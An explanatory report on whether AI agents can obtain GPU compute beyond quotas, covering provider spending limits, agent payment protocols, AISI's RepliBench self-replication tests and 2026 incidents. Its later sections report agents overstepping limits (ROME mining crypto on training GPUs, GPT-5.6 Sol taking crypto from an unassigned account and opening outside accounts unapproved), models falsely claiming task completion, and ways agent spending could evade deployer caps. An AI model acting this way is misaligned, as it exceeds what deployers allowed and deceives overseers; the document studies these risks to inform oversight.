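Runpod says it limits auto-pay to one attempt an hour to prevent excessive charges. An older Runpod guide says customers need an active balance of at least $100 to use auto-pay, though the current billing page doesn't mention this. If the rule still applies, an agent with $10 in its account couldn't use auto-pay until someone raised the balance to $100.

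Both companies can email the customer when the balance is low. Runpod customers can use this alert alongside auto-pay. If the alert goes to a mailbox that the agent reads, the agent could receive the warning instead of the deployer.

The older Runpod guide warns customers not to try several cards in a row when a payment fails, because people testing stolen cards do the same. Stripe may respond by automatically blocking the whole account, usually for up to 24 hours. An agent that tries three more cards after one is declined could leave itself unable to buy credit for a day.

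Vast.ai's version, autobilling, has no stated minimum time between charges. Vast.ai recommends setting the threshold to about a day's or a week's usual spending, with an email alert at around 75 percent of the threshold in case a charge fails. It also periodically charges saved cards to cover negative balances, even for customers who haven't turned on autobilling.

### How much one account can spend

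These rules give a rough upper bound on what an account like Runpod's can spend. Suppose the account starts with a balance of B dollars and the provider lets it spend L dollars an hour. Auto-pay adds A dollars at a time, at most once an hour. Over T hours, the account can spend no more than the smaller of two amounts:

**spend ≤ min(L × T, B + A × T)**

The account would spend L × T if it ran at the hourly limit the whole time. The account could have had at most B + A × T in money, because it started with B and received at most one payment of A each hour.

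With Runpod's limit of $80 an hour (L), a starting balance of $100 (B) and auto-pay of $50 an hour (A), an account can spend at most $1,300 in 24 hours (T). This is the smaller of L × T, which is $1,920, and B + A × T, which is $1,300. Without auto-pay, the account can spend only its $100 balance, which would last 75 minutes at $80 an hour. Over 30 days, the maximum is $36,100 with auto-pay and still $100 without it.

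How much the account can spend in a day depends heavily on the size of the refill. In the example, the account can spend $80 an hour for the first three or four hours, until it has used up the starting balance. After that it can average only $50 an hour, enough for about 16 GPUs at $3 each. A refill of $20 would reduce the day's maximum from $1,300 to $580. With a refill of $80 or more, only the hourly limit restricts spending.

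The bound is approximate. Runpod bills every five minutes, which at $80 an hour costs $6.67, so an account might slightly overshoot its balance before its machines stop. More importantly, Runpod raises L as the account builds up history, so a monthly estimate that uses $80 throughout may be too low.

The formula also assumes that money enters the account only through auto-pay. Runpod limits auto-pay to one charge an hour, but its billing page states no such limit for ordinary deposits. An agent that could buy credit with the saved card wouldn't have to wait for the next refill. L × T would still apply, as would the bank's limit on the card. If the card had $500 of credit left, an account that started with $100 could spend no more than $600, whatever its auto-pay settings.

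Vast.ai publishes no value for L and no limit on how often autobilling can charge the card. The balance is a ceiling for a customer with no card on file and no way to add money. For a customer with autobilling and a high-limit card, the remaining limits are the charges the bank will approve and the number of machines hosts have available.

### Several providers, one pot of money

The limits of separate providers add up. Runpod doesn't lower a customer's limit of $80 an hour when that customer also rents machines from DigitalOcean. If an agent had accounts at three providers that each allowed $80 an hour, it could spend up to $240 an hour in total. At $3 per GPU per hour, it could rent 26 GPUs from each provider, or 78 altogether.

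Opening accounts at more providers lets an agent rent more GPUs at once, but its money doesn't buy more computing unless one of the providers is cheaper. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1,300 buys about 433 GPU-hours, whether the agent spends it at one provider or three. Using those hours would take about 17 hours with one account limited to 26 GPUs, or less than six with three such accounts and 78 GPUs.

An agent that wants to run many separate copies of a small model can spread them over three companies without much trouble. Training one large model is harder to split up because the GPUs have to exchange data constantly, and connections between data centers are much slower than those inside one. For that job, 26 GPUs at each of three companies are a poor substitute for 78 in one cluster, so each provider's limit still matters.

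The limits also matter more when the agent has a lot of money. If its deployer's card had $100,000 of available credit, three accounts at $80 an hour would need more than 17 days to spend it, and a person might well notice in that time. If the agent had $1,300, it would run out on the first day, and the hourly limits would hardly affect how much it spent.

Several providers can auto-charge the same card. Runpod tries the card once an hour regardless of how often Vast.ai charges it, so the refills add up just as the hourly limits do. The card's own limit covers all of them because the issuing bank has to approve each charge. A cap on the card is therefore more useful to a deployer than a cap at any one provider, at least for purchases the agent makes with that card.

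Providers that bill afterward are an exception, because an agent can use more computing there than it can yet pay for. An agent with $1,300 could in principle run an eight-GPU machine at Lambda for a week and owe about $4,000 when the invoice arrived. The payment might then fail, but the agent would already have used the GPUs. CoreWeave bills monthly, so the delay is longer, and its machines are larger, but its sales team approves customers first. The total an agent can rent therefore depends on both its funds and how much credit each provider gives a new customer.

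## Can an agent pay for GPUs without a person at the checkout?

An agent can already rent GPUs without a person at the checkout, but at most sellers a person has to open the account first. Newer payment systems remove some of that work. Stripe lets an agent open accounts at dozens of software companies for a person who has signed in, but none of the four main GPU providers takes part. io.net, a compute marketplace, lets an agent top up an account with cryptocurrency if it has a key to that account. A few small services advertise machines that an agent can rent with any wallet that has enough funds.

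### Which steps need a person

Renting from an ordinary GPU cloud takes six steps: signing up, verifying the account, funding it, creating an API key, launching a machine and renewing the rental. Nous Research's *Lambda Labs Gpu Cloud* is a guide to renting from Lambda, written for Nous's open-source agent, Hermes, which loads it as instructions. In the guide, creating the account, adding a payment method and generating the API key all happen on Lambda's website. Once the key exists, software can launch the machine and renew the rental.

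| Step | What it involves at Lambda | Possible with only an API key? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign up | Creating an account on the website | No |
| Verify | Passing the $10 test charge | No |
| Fund | Adding a credit card | No |
| Create an API key | Generating one in the dashboard | No |
| Launch | Sending a request for a machine | Yes |
| Renew | Nothing, because the machine runs until the customer terminates it | Yes |

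To launch a machine, Hermes sends Lambda a request with a region, a machine type and the name of an SSH key for logging in. According to the guide, a machine with one GPU is ready in three to five minutes and a larger one in 10 to 15. The agent can also add SSH keys, list running machines and terminate them. The guide uses the website for only a few later tasks, such as creating permanent storage.

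Someone enters the card number once, and the agent need not be involved. Because the rental then renews by default, that person has in effect approved every later hour until the agent terminates the machine or the card stops working.

Other GPU clouds follow a similar order. Runpod's API key also comes from the company's console, according to a copy of its instructions for agents published by BrowserAct. At Hyperbolic, a smaller GPU cloud, the customer registers, verifies an email address and deposits funds before connecting an agent, according to Glama's *Hyperbolic GPU MCP Server*.

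Software can in principle fill in a sign-up form too, but Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* reported in August 2026 that agents often give up on registration, payment details and API keys and hand these tasks back to people. Papper was introducing a Cloudflare product meant to solve this problem, so he had a reason to stress it.

### How x402 works

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for something in the same exchange in which it asks for it. The name comes from HTTP, the rules by which browsers and other programs make requests to web servers. Every HTTP reply carries a number, such as 404 for a missing page. The number 402, "Payment Required", dates from the 1990s, but it had no payment system behind it, as Singh (2026), in *Agentic payments and x402, explained*, recounts. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402 in 2025 to supply one.

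Buyers pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value in ordinary money. The usual choice is USDC, worth about a dollar. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* and Singh describe the same sequence:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a data file.
2. The server replies with the number 402, the price, the currency and network it accepts, and the address to pay.
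3. The agent's software compares the price with its budget. If the price is acceptable, the software signs a payment with the wallet's secret key.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
5. The server verifies the payment. It can leave this, and the collection of the money, to an outside service called a facilitator.
6. The server delivers what the agent asked for, along with a receipt.

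A signature here is data that only the holder of the secret key can produce but anyone can check. Singh says the whole exchange takes well under a second.

An ordinary seller needs customers to have accounts so that it can recognize and bill them. With x402, the buyer sends payment with the request, so the seller doesn't need to bill anyone later. Browser Use, which runs web browsers for agents to operate, tells customers "Your crypto wallet is your account" in *Browser Agents Can Now Pay With Crypto*. It accepts x402 payments without a sign-up, card or API key.

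Apify hosts programs that agents can run. According to its *Agentic payments with x402 protocol*, an agent makes one payment and gets a prepaid API token. The token works much like an ordinary API key, but it isn't tied to an account holder. Apify describes the feature as experimental.

A rented machine complicates this because the rental continues after the payment. The seller has to know which later requests come from the renter, or a stranger could extend the rental or shut the machine down. The seller can do this with a wallet address or a rental number, neither of which requires a name.

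x402 only covers payment, so a GPU cloud could still demand a passport before accepting it. Sellers who want to skip the account can do so, and sellers who want to know their customers lose nothing by using the protocol.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo Labs, which develops a blockchain for stablecoin payments, wrote a second protocol for the same purpose, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). It is based on an open specification at the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The basic exchange described in Stripe's *MPP* is nearly identical to x402's. The agent requests a paid resource, gets a 402 reply with the payment details, authorizes the payment, and repeats the request. Software built for MPP can also buy from existing x402 services, according to Cloudflare.

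The two protocols differ mainly in how buyers can pay. x402 uses stablecoins, while MPP's *Frequently asked questions* lists stablecoins, payment cards and Lightning (a network for fast Bitcoin payments) as already in use. A buyer who pays by card needs no cryptocurrency wallet, and Stripe issues a Shared Payment Token that lets the seller charge the card without seeing its number.

A card payment over MPP can therefore be traced to a bank's customer, while a stablecoin payment may be traceable only to a wallet. A GPU cloud that adopted MPP could accept cards and refuse stablecoins. It would then know about as much about its customers as Runpod now knows about those who pay by card.

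MPP also handles ongoing purchases better. MPP's *Charge* describes the simplest type of payment, a fixed amount that the server collects before it responds. MPP also has subscriptions that renew each billing period and sessions for pay-as-you-go use. In a session, the buyer sets money aside once and then signs vouchers as the bill grows, without a separate blockchain transfer for each one.

Sessions suit machine rental. A GPU at $3 an hour costs five cents a minute, so a seller that wanted payment every minute would need 60 charges an hour. With a session, it could collect a voucher each minute and stop the machine when the vouchers stopped. Unlike Lambda and CoreWeave, which bill afterward, the seller wouldn't have to lend the agent computing time, so it would have less reason to check the buyer's credit.

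### io.net's service for agents

io.net rents out GPUs that belong to many separate owners. On March 25, 2026, it announced a service that lets agents rent them, which its press release calls Agent Compute and its website calls Agent Cloud. In the release, reprinted in The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), io.net says agents can start groups of GPUs, run work on them and release them "without human intervention". It claims prices up to 70 percent below those of traditional cloud providers.

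The announcement on io.net's blog, in the section *Ai Infrastructure Compute*, lists company logins, KYC checks and approval procedures as barriers that require a person, and says that Agent Cloud removes "the need for a human in the equation". *io.net Agent Cloud*, an article from BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, repeats this in stronger terms, describing rentals without any KYC form or login.

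io.net's own documentation doesn't bear this out. According to *Agent Cloud*, as it stood in mid-November 2026, the user first copies a personal API key from the io.net dashboard into the agent's settings. io.net's command-line tool, described in PyPI's *ionet-cloud*, likewise starts with a token from the company's console. So somebody has to have an account, as at Lambda. Whether io.net checks that person's identity is a separate question, which the setup instructions don't address.

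With the key in place, the agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI agents to outside tools. It can browse the hardware, estimate a price, and rent and shut down machines. By default, it pays in advance for a set number of hours.

x402 comes in when the account is short of credit. Suppose an agent wants eight GPUs for an hour at $3 each, which costs $24, and the account holds $10. io.net replies with a bill for the missing $14 plus a payment fee, payable in USDC. The agent sends the money from a wallet and repeats its request. Nobody has to return to the dashboard, and the smallest top-up is $1.

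The wallet here supplements the account without replacing it, so the account's balance no longer limits spending. A deployer who deposits $100 at io.net and gives the agent a separate wallet containing $1,000 has made $1,100 available for GPUs, less fees.

The system is still rather fragile. An agent must send the exact amount on the bill, because io.net can't match any other payment to it. If an agent rounds $16.04 up to $17, it gets no machine, and the customer has to ask the support team for a refund. The September version of *Agent Cloud* was more lenient with underpayments, holding them until the rest arrived.

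io.net also offers open-ended rentals, which it bills as they run. Its software requires a number of hours for these too, but the number doesn't limit how long the machine lasts, so a deployer could easily mistake it for a safeguard. The agent can't add credit through Agent Cloud while such a rental is running, except by making another request that the account can't cover.

The size of the marketplace is uncertain. In a press release, io.net claimed more than 10,000 GPUs in 138 regions, while two months later BlockEden.xyz reported about 30,000 in the same number of regions. io.net also called itself the world's largest decentralized GPU network, but BlockEden.xyz ranks a competitor, Aethir, far ahead, with over 435,000 GPU containers. The io.net figures count listed GPUs, and an agent may find far fewer available at a given moment.

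There is even less outside evidence of use. API Evangelist, a directory of software interfaces, lists io.net's server for agents, which confirms that the service exists. BlockEden.xyz reports more than $20 million in computing rentals at io.net in early 2026, but that figure doesn't separate agents from human customers, and part of that period came before the launch. Neither source measures how many agents have rented a GPU or paid for one by themselves.

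### Opening accounts for a person Stripe knows

Stripe and Cloudflare take a different approach, letting an agent open an account on a person's behalf. Cloudflare (2026) describes how this works with Stripe Projects. The person signs in to Stripe and links a payment method. The agent then searches a catalog for the service it needs, and Stripe vouches for the person to the seller. If Cloudflare has no account under the person's email address, it creates one and returns a key for the agent. If an account already exists, the person must first give the agent access to it.

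In this arrangement, the seller identifies the person who signed in to Stripe, and the agent acts in that person's name. E2B, which sells isolated environments for running code, explains that Stripe can vouch for Stripe users because it already knows them and has their payment method. Cloudflare's announcement doesn't explain how thoroughly Stripe has checked them. For many users, Stripe may have an email address and a card but no identity document.

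A person may not read the terms of every new account an agent opens. Cloudflare requires a human to accept its terms of service, but Stripe's documentation describes an option to accept providers' terms without a prompt.

Stripe limits what each provider can charge. Cloudflare gives the default as $100 a month, but Kernel, which rents out web browsers for agents, warns that it is often $50 and that charges above it fail. The limit applies to each provider separately, so in Stripe's example, a user with a $100 limit and three providers can spend $300. Banna counted 49 providers in June 2026 (*Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*), and there were more than 60 by late November. An agent that used 60 of them at $100 each could spend $6,000 a month.

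Stripe tells users who want to cap their combined spending to set individual limits that add up to the cap. Users set these limits in the same command-line tool that the agent uses. Stripe's documentation doesn't mention any extra approval for raising a limit, so a deployer would be wise to check whether the agent can raise one itself.

An agent can't yet get a GPU from CoreWeave, Lambda, Runpod or Vast.ai this way, because none of them was on Stripe's list in late November. Most companies on the list sell databases, hosting and other parts of a web application. Stripe says Runpod already uses it for checkout and fraud prevention, so Runpod would be a natural addition. If Runpod joined, a limit of $100 a month would restrict an agent far more than Runpod's own hourly limit does.

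Cloudflare also lets an agent put a small web application online without identifying a person behind it. The agent uses a temporary account that requires no sign-up, and Cloudflare deletes the account after 60 minutes unless somebody claims it. The software developer Simon Willison tried this with a small application that an agent had built, and reported in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (2026) that it worked as advertised.

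The same offer would be expensive for a GPU cloud. An hour on eight GPUs at $3 each would cost the provider $24 in lost rent each time an agent asked, and the provider would have no customer record it could use to refuse a second request.

### Paying for a model's answer or for a machine

Many services that accept x402 sell something much smaller than a machine. For example, Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets website owners charge agents, and Cloudflare says the first sellers using it charge for access to data interfaces, software tools and tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure model usage. At Browser Use, a payment buys one run of a browser agent.

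An agent that pays for a model's answer uses someone else's GPU for perhaps a few seconds. The seller chooses the model and can refuse requests. An agent that rents a machine can install its own software, train a model or run a copy of itself, and the seller may never learn what it ran. Hyperscaler GPU quotas restrict machine rentals, so the growth of x402 doesn't by itself show that agents are getting around those quotas. Singh, whose employer sells x402 tools, counts over 100 million payments since 2025, but many may have been for fractions of a cent.

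For some jobs, an agent can still buy a model's output instead of renting a GPU. It doesn't need its own GPU to summarize a thousand documents if it can pay to use an existing model. But to adapt a model to Korean speech, it needs either a GPU or a seller that offers such training as a service.

Paying for a single GPU job falls between the two. Socket, a catalog of software packages, lists one that sells jobs on a GPU network called Prism over x402. Its example price is $0.30 per job, and its settings suggest a default of 15 minutes on a GPU with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, which could run a small model. That works out to $1.20 an hour.

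A few services say they rent out whole machines this way. x402station's *vpsagent.fly.dev* describes VpsAgent, which offers servers without GPUs to any wallet that pays in USDC, with no account or API key. Prices run from $0.50 for a short rental to $359.99 for the largest long-term one. VpsAgent collects payment only once the machine can be reached. x402station recorded this three hours after it first noticed the service.

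ClawKit lists an add-on called x402-compute for the agent software OpenClaw. ClawKit says agents can use it to rent, manage and shut down GPU servers, paying in USDC.

| Seller | What an x402 payment buys | Account needed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | One run of a browser agent | No |
| Apify | A prepaid token for running hosted programs | No |
| Prism | A GPU job | Not stated |
| VpsAgent | A server without GPUs | No |
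| x402-compute | A server with or without GPUs | Not stated |
| io.net | Credit toward a GPU machine | Yes |

The table's entries come from the sellers or from listings that repeat their descriptions, and the smaller services may have few or no machines on a given day. If one of them works as advertised, the answer to the weak question from the beginning, whether an agent can get some GPUs elsewhere, is yes, even for an agent with no account anywhere. The strong question remains almost entirely open, since no seller in the table has shown that it can supply a large cluster to an unknown buyer.

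### Bounded budgets and unknown payers

Supporters argue that agent payments limit how much a deployer can lose, because a wallet holding $50 can't pay out more than $50. Lambda bills after use, which sets no such limit.

Spending rules can limit the loss further. Singh warns that text hidden in a web page could trick an agent into paying the wrong party, and recommends small balances, approved recipients and caps on each payment. In Singh's example tool, an unattended agent can't pay unless someone has set a maximum. Cloudflare plans similar rules for its wallets. When it announced the wallets in August 2026, users could only reserve a name, with funding and payments to come later, according to The Block's *Cloudflare kicks off stablecoin wallet rollout for AI agents* (2026).

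A budget of this kind limits spending only while the deployer controls where the money comes from. If the deployer refills the wallet automatically, the arrangement becomes something like auto-pay. If the agent earns money or finds another wallet, the budget doesn't limit that money.

Each payment also leaves a record. According to MPP's *Stripe*, sellers who use Stripe's version of MPP get an entry, labeled as a machine payment, for each successful stablecoin charge and each session settlement of at least one cent. Blockchain transfers are public, so a deployer who funds one wallet can see an agent's purchases from several GPU sellers in one place instead of on separate bills from Runpod and Vast.ai. The record shows when money moved, but not what the agent ran on the machine.

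The seller has less information about who is buying. Papper concedes that a merchant visited by an agent today "may know little about them as a user", even though a person or organization is behind the agent. Cloudflare offers a readable name that links the agent to its owner's Cloudflare account, but using the name is optional, and users can remain pseudonymous (Fortune, 2026). Merchants may decide to favor agents that identify themselves.

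The payer may still be identifiable. Fortune describes wallets that users fund by bank transfer, so a bank would have a name on file, much as it does for a card. But investigators would trace the payment only after the agent had used the GPUs, and they may find no name if the money never passed through a company that checks its customers' identities.

It is also hard for a seller to limit how much each customer rents if it doesn't know who is paying. Runpod can hold an account to $80 an hour because it knows which machines belong to the account. A seller without accounts could set the same limit for each wallet, but an agent can create new wallets at almost no cost and divide its money among them. Only the agent's money and the number of available machines would then firmly limit how much it could rent. Papper similarly argues that free trials are hard to offer when one person can run dozens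 of agents.

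## Have AI agents shown that they can obtain compute by themselves?

In simulated tests in 2025, AI models were good at using a cloud provider's website and launching machines, but they failed an identity check completely. These tests are the best evidence so far, since a seller's claim that any agent with a wallet can rent its machines doesn't show that agents manage to do it. However, the tested models are now outdated, and the tests didn't cover an agent that reaches a quota and looks for a second provider. There also appears to be no public account of an agent doing this outside a test.

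### How RepliBench works

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that tests advanced AI models, published RepliBench. It tests the separate abilities a model would have to combine to copy itself across the internet without human help. The copies would need machines to run on, so some tasks require an agent to obtain compute or the money to pay for it.

According to AISI's *RepliBench*, earlier researchers had tested parts of this problem, such as whether an agent can copy a model from one machine to another. The comparable test suites from Google DeepMind and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contain only a few tasks each, according to the *RepliBench* page on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks tests of dangerous AI abilities.

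AISI worked backward from success to identify four abilities that replication would require, and wrote tasks for each. The first concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run a copy.

| Ability | What the model must do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a protected system | Move a set of weights to another server despite security measures |
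| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or compute | Sign up for an AWS account |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy itself on new machines | Create working copies across a network |
| Persistence | Keep its access to those machines over time | Set up software to control a network of machines |

The tasks fall into 20 families. AISI puts the number of tasks at 65 in one part of its announcement and 86 in another, and TakeOverBench also gives 86. AISI says it tested seven models.

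For safety, AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and, where it could, replaced outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors with simulated ones. In the AWS task, the agent had to pass simulated email and text-message verification. In another task, it had to create a bitcoin wallet and send a payment. A simulated provider has no fraud team and loses no money on a bad customer, so these tasks were probably easier than their real equivalents.

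### Launching machines and proving identity

The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. TakeOverBench lists a score of 68 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

The models did especially well at obtaining compute. AISI found that they could navigate providers' websites, launch machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions. It describes these as tasks with well-defined interfaces, where the agent can see its options and what each one does. Real GPU clouds work hard to make their interfaces clear, because confusing ones drive away human customers. This part of the result therefore probably also applies to companies such as Lambda, where launching a machine takes a single request.

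The models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but all of them completely failed AISI's simulated know-your-customer check. AISI concluded that models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without a person's help. It expected this barrier to weaken and later models to do substantially better on the check.

The failed identity check matters most for an agent that starts with neither money nor an account, because such an agent might need a bank or a card company to accept it as a customer. An agent whose deployer has given it a card number or a funded wallet only has to meet the GPU seller's requirements, and several sellers ask new customers for a card or a deposit instead of an identity document. An agent with an API key to a funded account needs only the skill at which the models did best.

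AISI also saw behavior that makes the scores harder to interpret. Some models did nothing but claimed to have finished the task. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Some stopped early despite instructions not to. If AISI counted all of these as failures, the scores understate what the models could have done had they kept trying.

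### What ten tries can show

AISI's scores use a measure called pass@10. A model gets ten tries at a task, and one success is enough to pass. If each try succeeds with probability p, and one try doesn't affect the next, the chance of passing is:

**pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰**

| Success rate on a single try | pass@10 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 7% | 52% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

A model can therefore score above 50 percent on a task that it completes only about once in 14 tries. That success rate would be too low for most products, but it is a more reasonable standard for a safety test because an agent trying to obtain a GPU may need to succeed only once.

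Researchers can let an agent retry with a simulated provider as often as they like, but a real provider may not allow ten tries. The fraud controls at Runpod's payment processor, for example, can block an account for a day after several failed cards. However, an agent that one company turns away can try another, and there are dozens of GPU sellers.

AISI tested the steps separately, but a real attempt would have to complete them in sequence. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four steps, and one try at each, would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. AISI therefore draws conclusions mainly from failure, because a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate itself, while one that can might still fail to combine them.

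Getting more compute takes fewer steps than self-replication. An agent needs an account, a way to pay and a machine, and its deployer may already have supplied the first two. It doesn't have to obtain its own weights, copy itself or hide from anyone. The models' weakness at replication and persistence is therefore much less reassuring about whether agents can get around quotas than about whether they can create runaway copies.

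### Results from late 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives newer results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on these. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

The 11 evaluations behind the 60 percent also cover obtaining weights, replicating and persisting, so the figure isn't a success rate for renting GPUs. It also isn't directly comparable with the April scores, which came from all 20 evaluations. A breakdown of the five highest-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025 is more useful for assessing compute. Those models did best at obtaining compute and money, but still struggled to deploy themselves on new machines and keep their access. The pattern was the same in the spring.

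AISI doesn't say how those five models did on the identity check, so its report leaves open whether the forecast was correct. AISI says models were unlikely to succeed at replication in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, so a model that passes them might fail with an actual provider.

A model could also hold back on purpose during a test, which would make its scores too low. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of this. It found no case in which a model wrote about intending to underperform, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor could read only what the models wrote, so AISI doesn't rule out that some held back without saying so.

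All of these results are old by the standards of AI. AISI's list of posts through October 26, 2026 includes no newer RepliBench scores and no second trends report. By April 2026, TakeOverBench already listed 13 months without an update, apparently because AISI didn't name the models behind its later figures.

AISI has since tested much newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the work it lists on them is mostly about hacking and unsanctioned behavior. Another of its 2026 posts reports that agents do better when a test allows them more computing power, so older tests with tight limits may have understated what models could do.

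Current agents are probably better at obtaining compute than the models of 2025, but AISI hasn't published how much better. A deployer would be unwise to assume that its agents would fail the identity check that models failed in April 2025. Newer models can probably still do what the 2025 models could, such as launch a virtual machine.

### Able to, or inclined to

RepliBench tested whether models could obtain compute when told to, so its results are evidence of ability. They don't show whether an agent would look for more compute without being told to. A model can have the ability without the inclination, in which case it stops at its quota and tells its deployer, or the inclination without the ability, in which case it tries to sign up elsewhere and fails.

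AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that even a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or that it would try to do so spontaneously.

In April 2025, AISI cited experiments in which models had tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control, and suggested that models might be limited mainly by their abilities, not their motivations. In December, it said there wasn't yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both statements can be true, because experimenters can build situations that give a model a strong reason to escape, and such situations may be rare in ordinary use.

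Neither statement is much evidence about renting GPUs, because an agent can seek more compute without trying to escape. Suppose it has to finish a job by Friday, the job needs 16 GPUs, the AWS account is limited to eight, and a Runpod key is in the same settings file. Renting the other eight from Runpod would help if the deployer only wanted the job done, but it would breach the deployer's limits if the quota was intentional. The agent may have no way to tell which is true.

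Two incidents come closer to showing this inclination. The first involved ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, ROME used GPUs meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to and its task didn't require it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers.

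ROME's developers reported "unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity" for cryptocurrency mining, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. They attributed the behavior to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful actions and can also encourage unwanted ones. The developers had already given ROME these GPUs, so it didn't obtain compute from a new provider. A quota wouldn't have prevented the mining, because it limits how many GPUs an account runs, not what they are used for. But mining earns cryptocurrency, which some GPU sellers accept as payment. Neither article reports that ROME spent any.

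The second incident became public in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was working as a coding agent and didn't have enough cryptocurrency to finish a task. It took some from an account that nobody had assigned to it, finished the task and didn't report what it had done. The currency belonged to a test network and had no real value.

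This episode is the closest match to an agent reaching its quota, though it didn't involve compute. The agent ran short of something it needed and found a substitute instead of stopping to ask. A single episode can't show how often agents behave this way, and an agent might treat play money more casually than a company's card. Still, it shows that an ordinary programming task can lead an agent to acquire resources without being told to.

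### Cases outside the simulations

There seems to be no documented case of an agent reaching its quota limit at one provider and then renting compute from another. Several incidents from 2026 share some features of this scenario.

The nearest case comes from OpenAI's account of outside tests of its models. During an AISI cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies that provide network services, without the testers' approval. The incident involved no GPUs or quotas, but it matters for the first of the four gates because the companies were real and the model acted on its own initiative. RepliBench had shown a model opening an account only in a simulated sign-up.

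In May 2026, an agent trying to index a hobbyist computer network ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day, according to Logan Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Kelly notes that the story rests on a network operator's write-up and the deployer's own messages. The agent overspent within one provider, and account controls that have existed for years would have blocked the overspending, according to InfoQ (2026).

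Agents can also obtain compute without becoming customers. In some 2026 incidents, agents used other parties' systems without paying, including the OpenAI agents described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Checks on new customers don't prevent this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a May 2026 experiment that tested whether models could copy themselves onto machines they had broken into.

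### Why a case might go unnoticed

The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a case would be hard to recognize. If an agent reached its quota at AWS and then rented from Runpod, AWS could see the first event and Runpod the second, but only the deployer could connect them, and it would have to check both accounts.

A deployer that did notice might not think the event worth reporting. If the deployer had given the agent keys to both accounts, the second rental could look like good service, and the worst result might be a slightly larger bill. The ROME and GPT-5.6 Sol incidents became public because their developers, unlike most companies that use agents, were studying the models and chose to write up what they found.

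Agents have also had little time to produce such a case. io.net launched its service for agents in March 2026, and Cloudflare's wallets couldn't yet hold money in August. Tools that let agents move money have been spreading for somewhat longer. AISI examined more than 1,000 public servers that connect agents to financial tools and found that those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let agents carry out transactions rather than only read data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't verify that the tools worked.

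A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give an agent a job too large for its quota, a funded wallet and access to a simulated second provider, without saying whether it may use the wallet or the provider. They could then count how often the agent stops and asks, requests a higher quota, makes do with fewer GPUs or rents elsewhere. A second version, in which the deployer states that the quota is a deliberate limit, would show how much that statement changes the agent's behavior. AISI has named testing whole replication sequences in realistic environments as a next step. The test proposed here would be considerably cheaper because it would cover only the step of obtaining compute.

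## What keeps a company's own agent from moving work to another provider?

Some jobs are hard to move to another provider because they depend on systems at the hyperscaler. Others can move in minutes. A deployer can't be sure what its agent will do with those jobs when it reaches a quota, so the deployer has to control the agent's money, keys and network connections.

### What has to move

A job needs its data, software and passwords at the new provider, along with a network connection to anything else it uses and a way to deliver its results. The table compares the Korean speech project from Google's forum with an invented job that updates an online shop's recommendations every hour.

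| What the job needs | Adapting a speech model | Updating a shop's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A folder of recordings | Live sales records in the hyperscaler's database |
| Software | One container image | A container image and several of the hyperscaler's own services |
| Secrets | Perhaps one storage password | Credentials that the hyperscaler issues to its own machines |
| Network access | The public internet | The company's private network |
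| Place where people use the results | Anywhere, as a downloaded file | The shop's website, on the same private network |

A container image packages a program with the other software it needs, so the program runs in much the same way on any suitable machine. The speech project could run from one image at almost any GPU provider. Vast.ai's *General FAQ* says the marketplace supplies only Linux machines running Docker containers, the most common kind, so a job already packaged as a Docker image needs little or no change to run there.

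A job that runs an existing model can be even easier to move, because the agent can download an openly available model from the internet instead of copying it from the hyperscaler. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At 1 gigabit per second, the download takes about two minutes.

The shop's job is much harder to move, as CoreWeave's setup guide shows. CoreWeave's storage accepts the same commands as S3, AWS's storage service, so a program written for S3 can use it with few changes. But an administrator must first create an access policy, or every request fails. Clusters have a separate permission system. If the job needs a database on the company's private network, the company may also need a dedicated link to CoreWeave, available through Equinix, a data-center company, or Megaport, a network provider. An agent with a token for creating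 clusters can't necessarily create the access policy, change permissions or set up the link.

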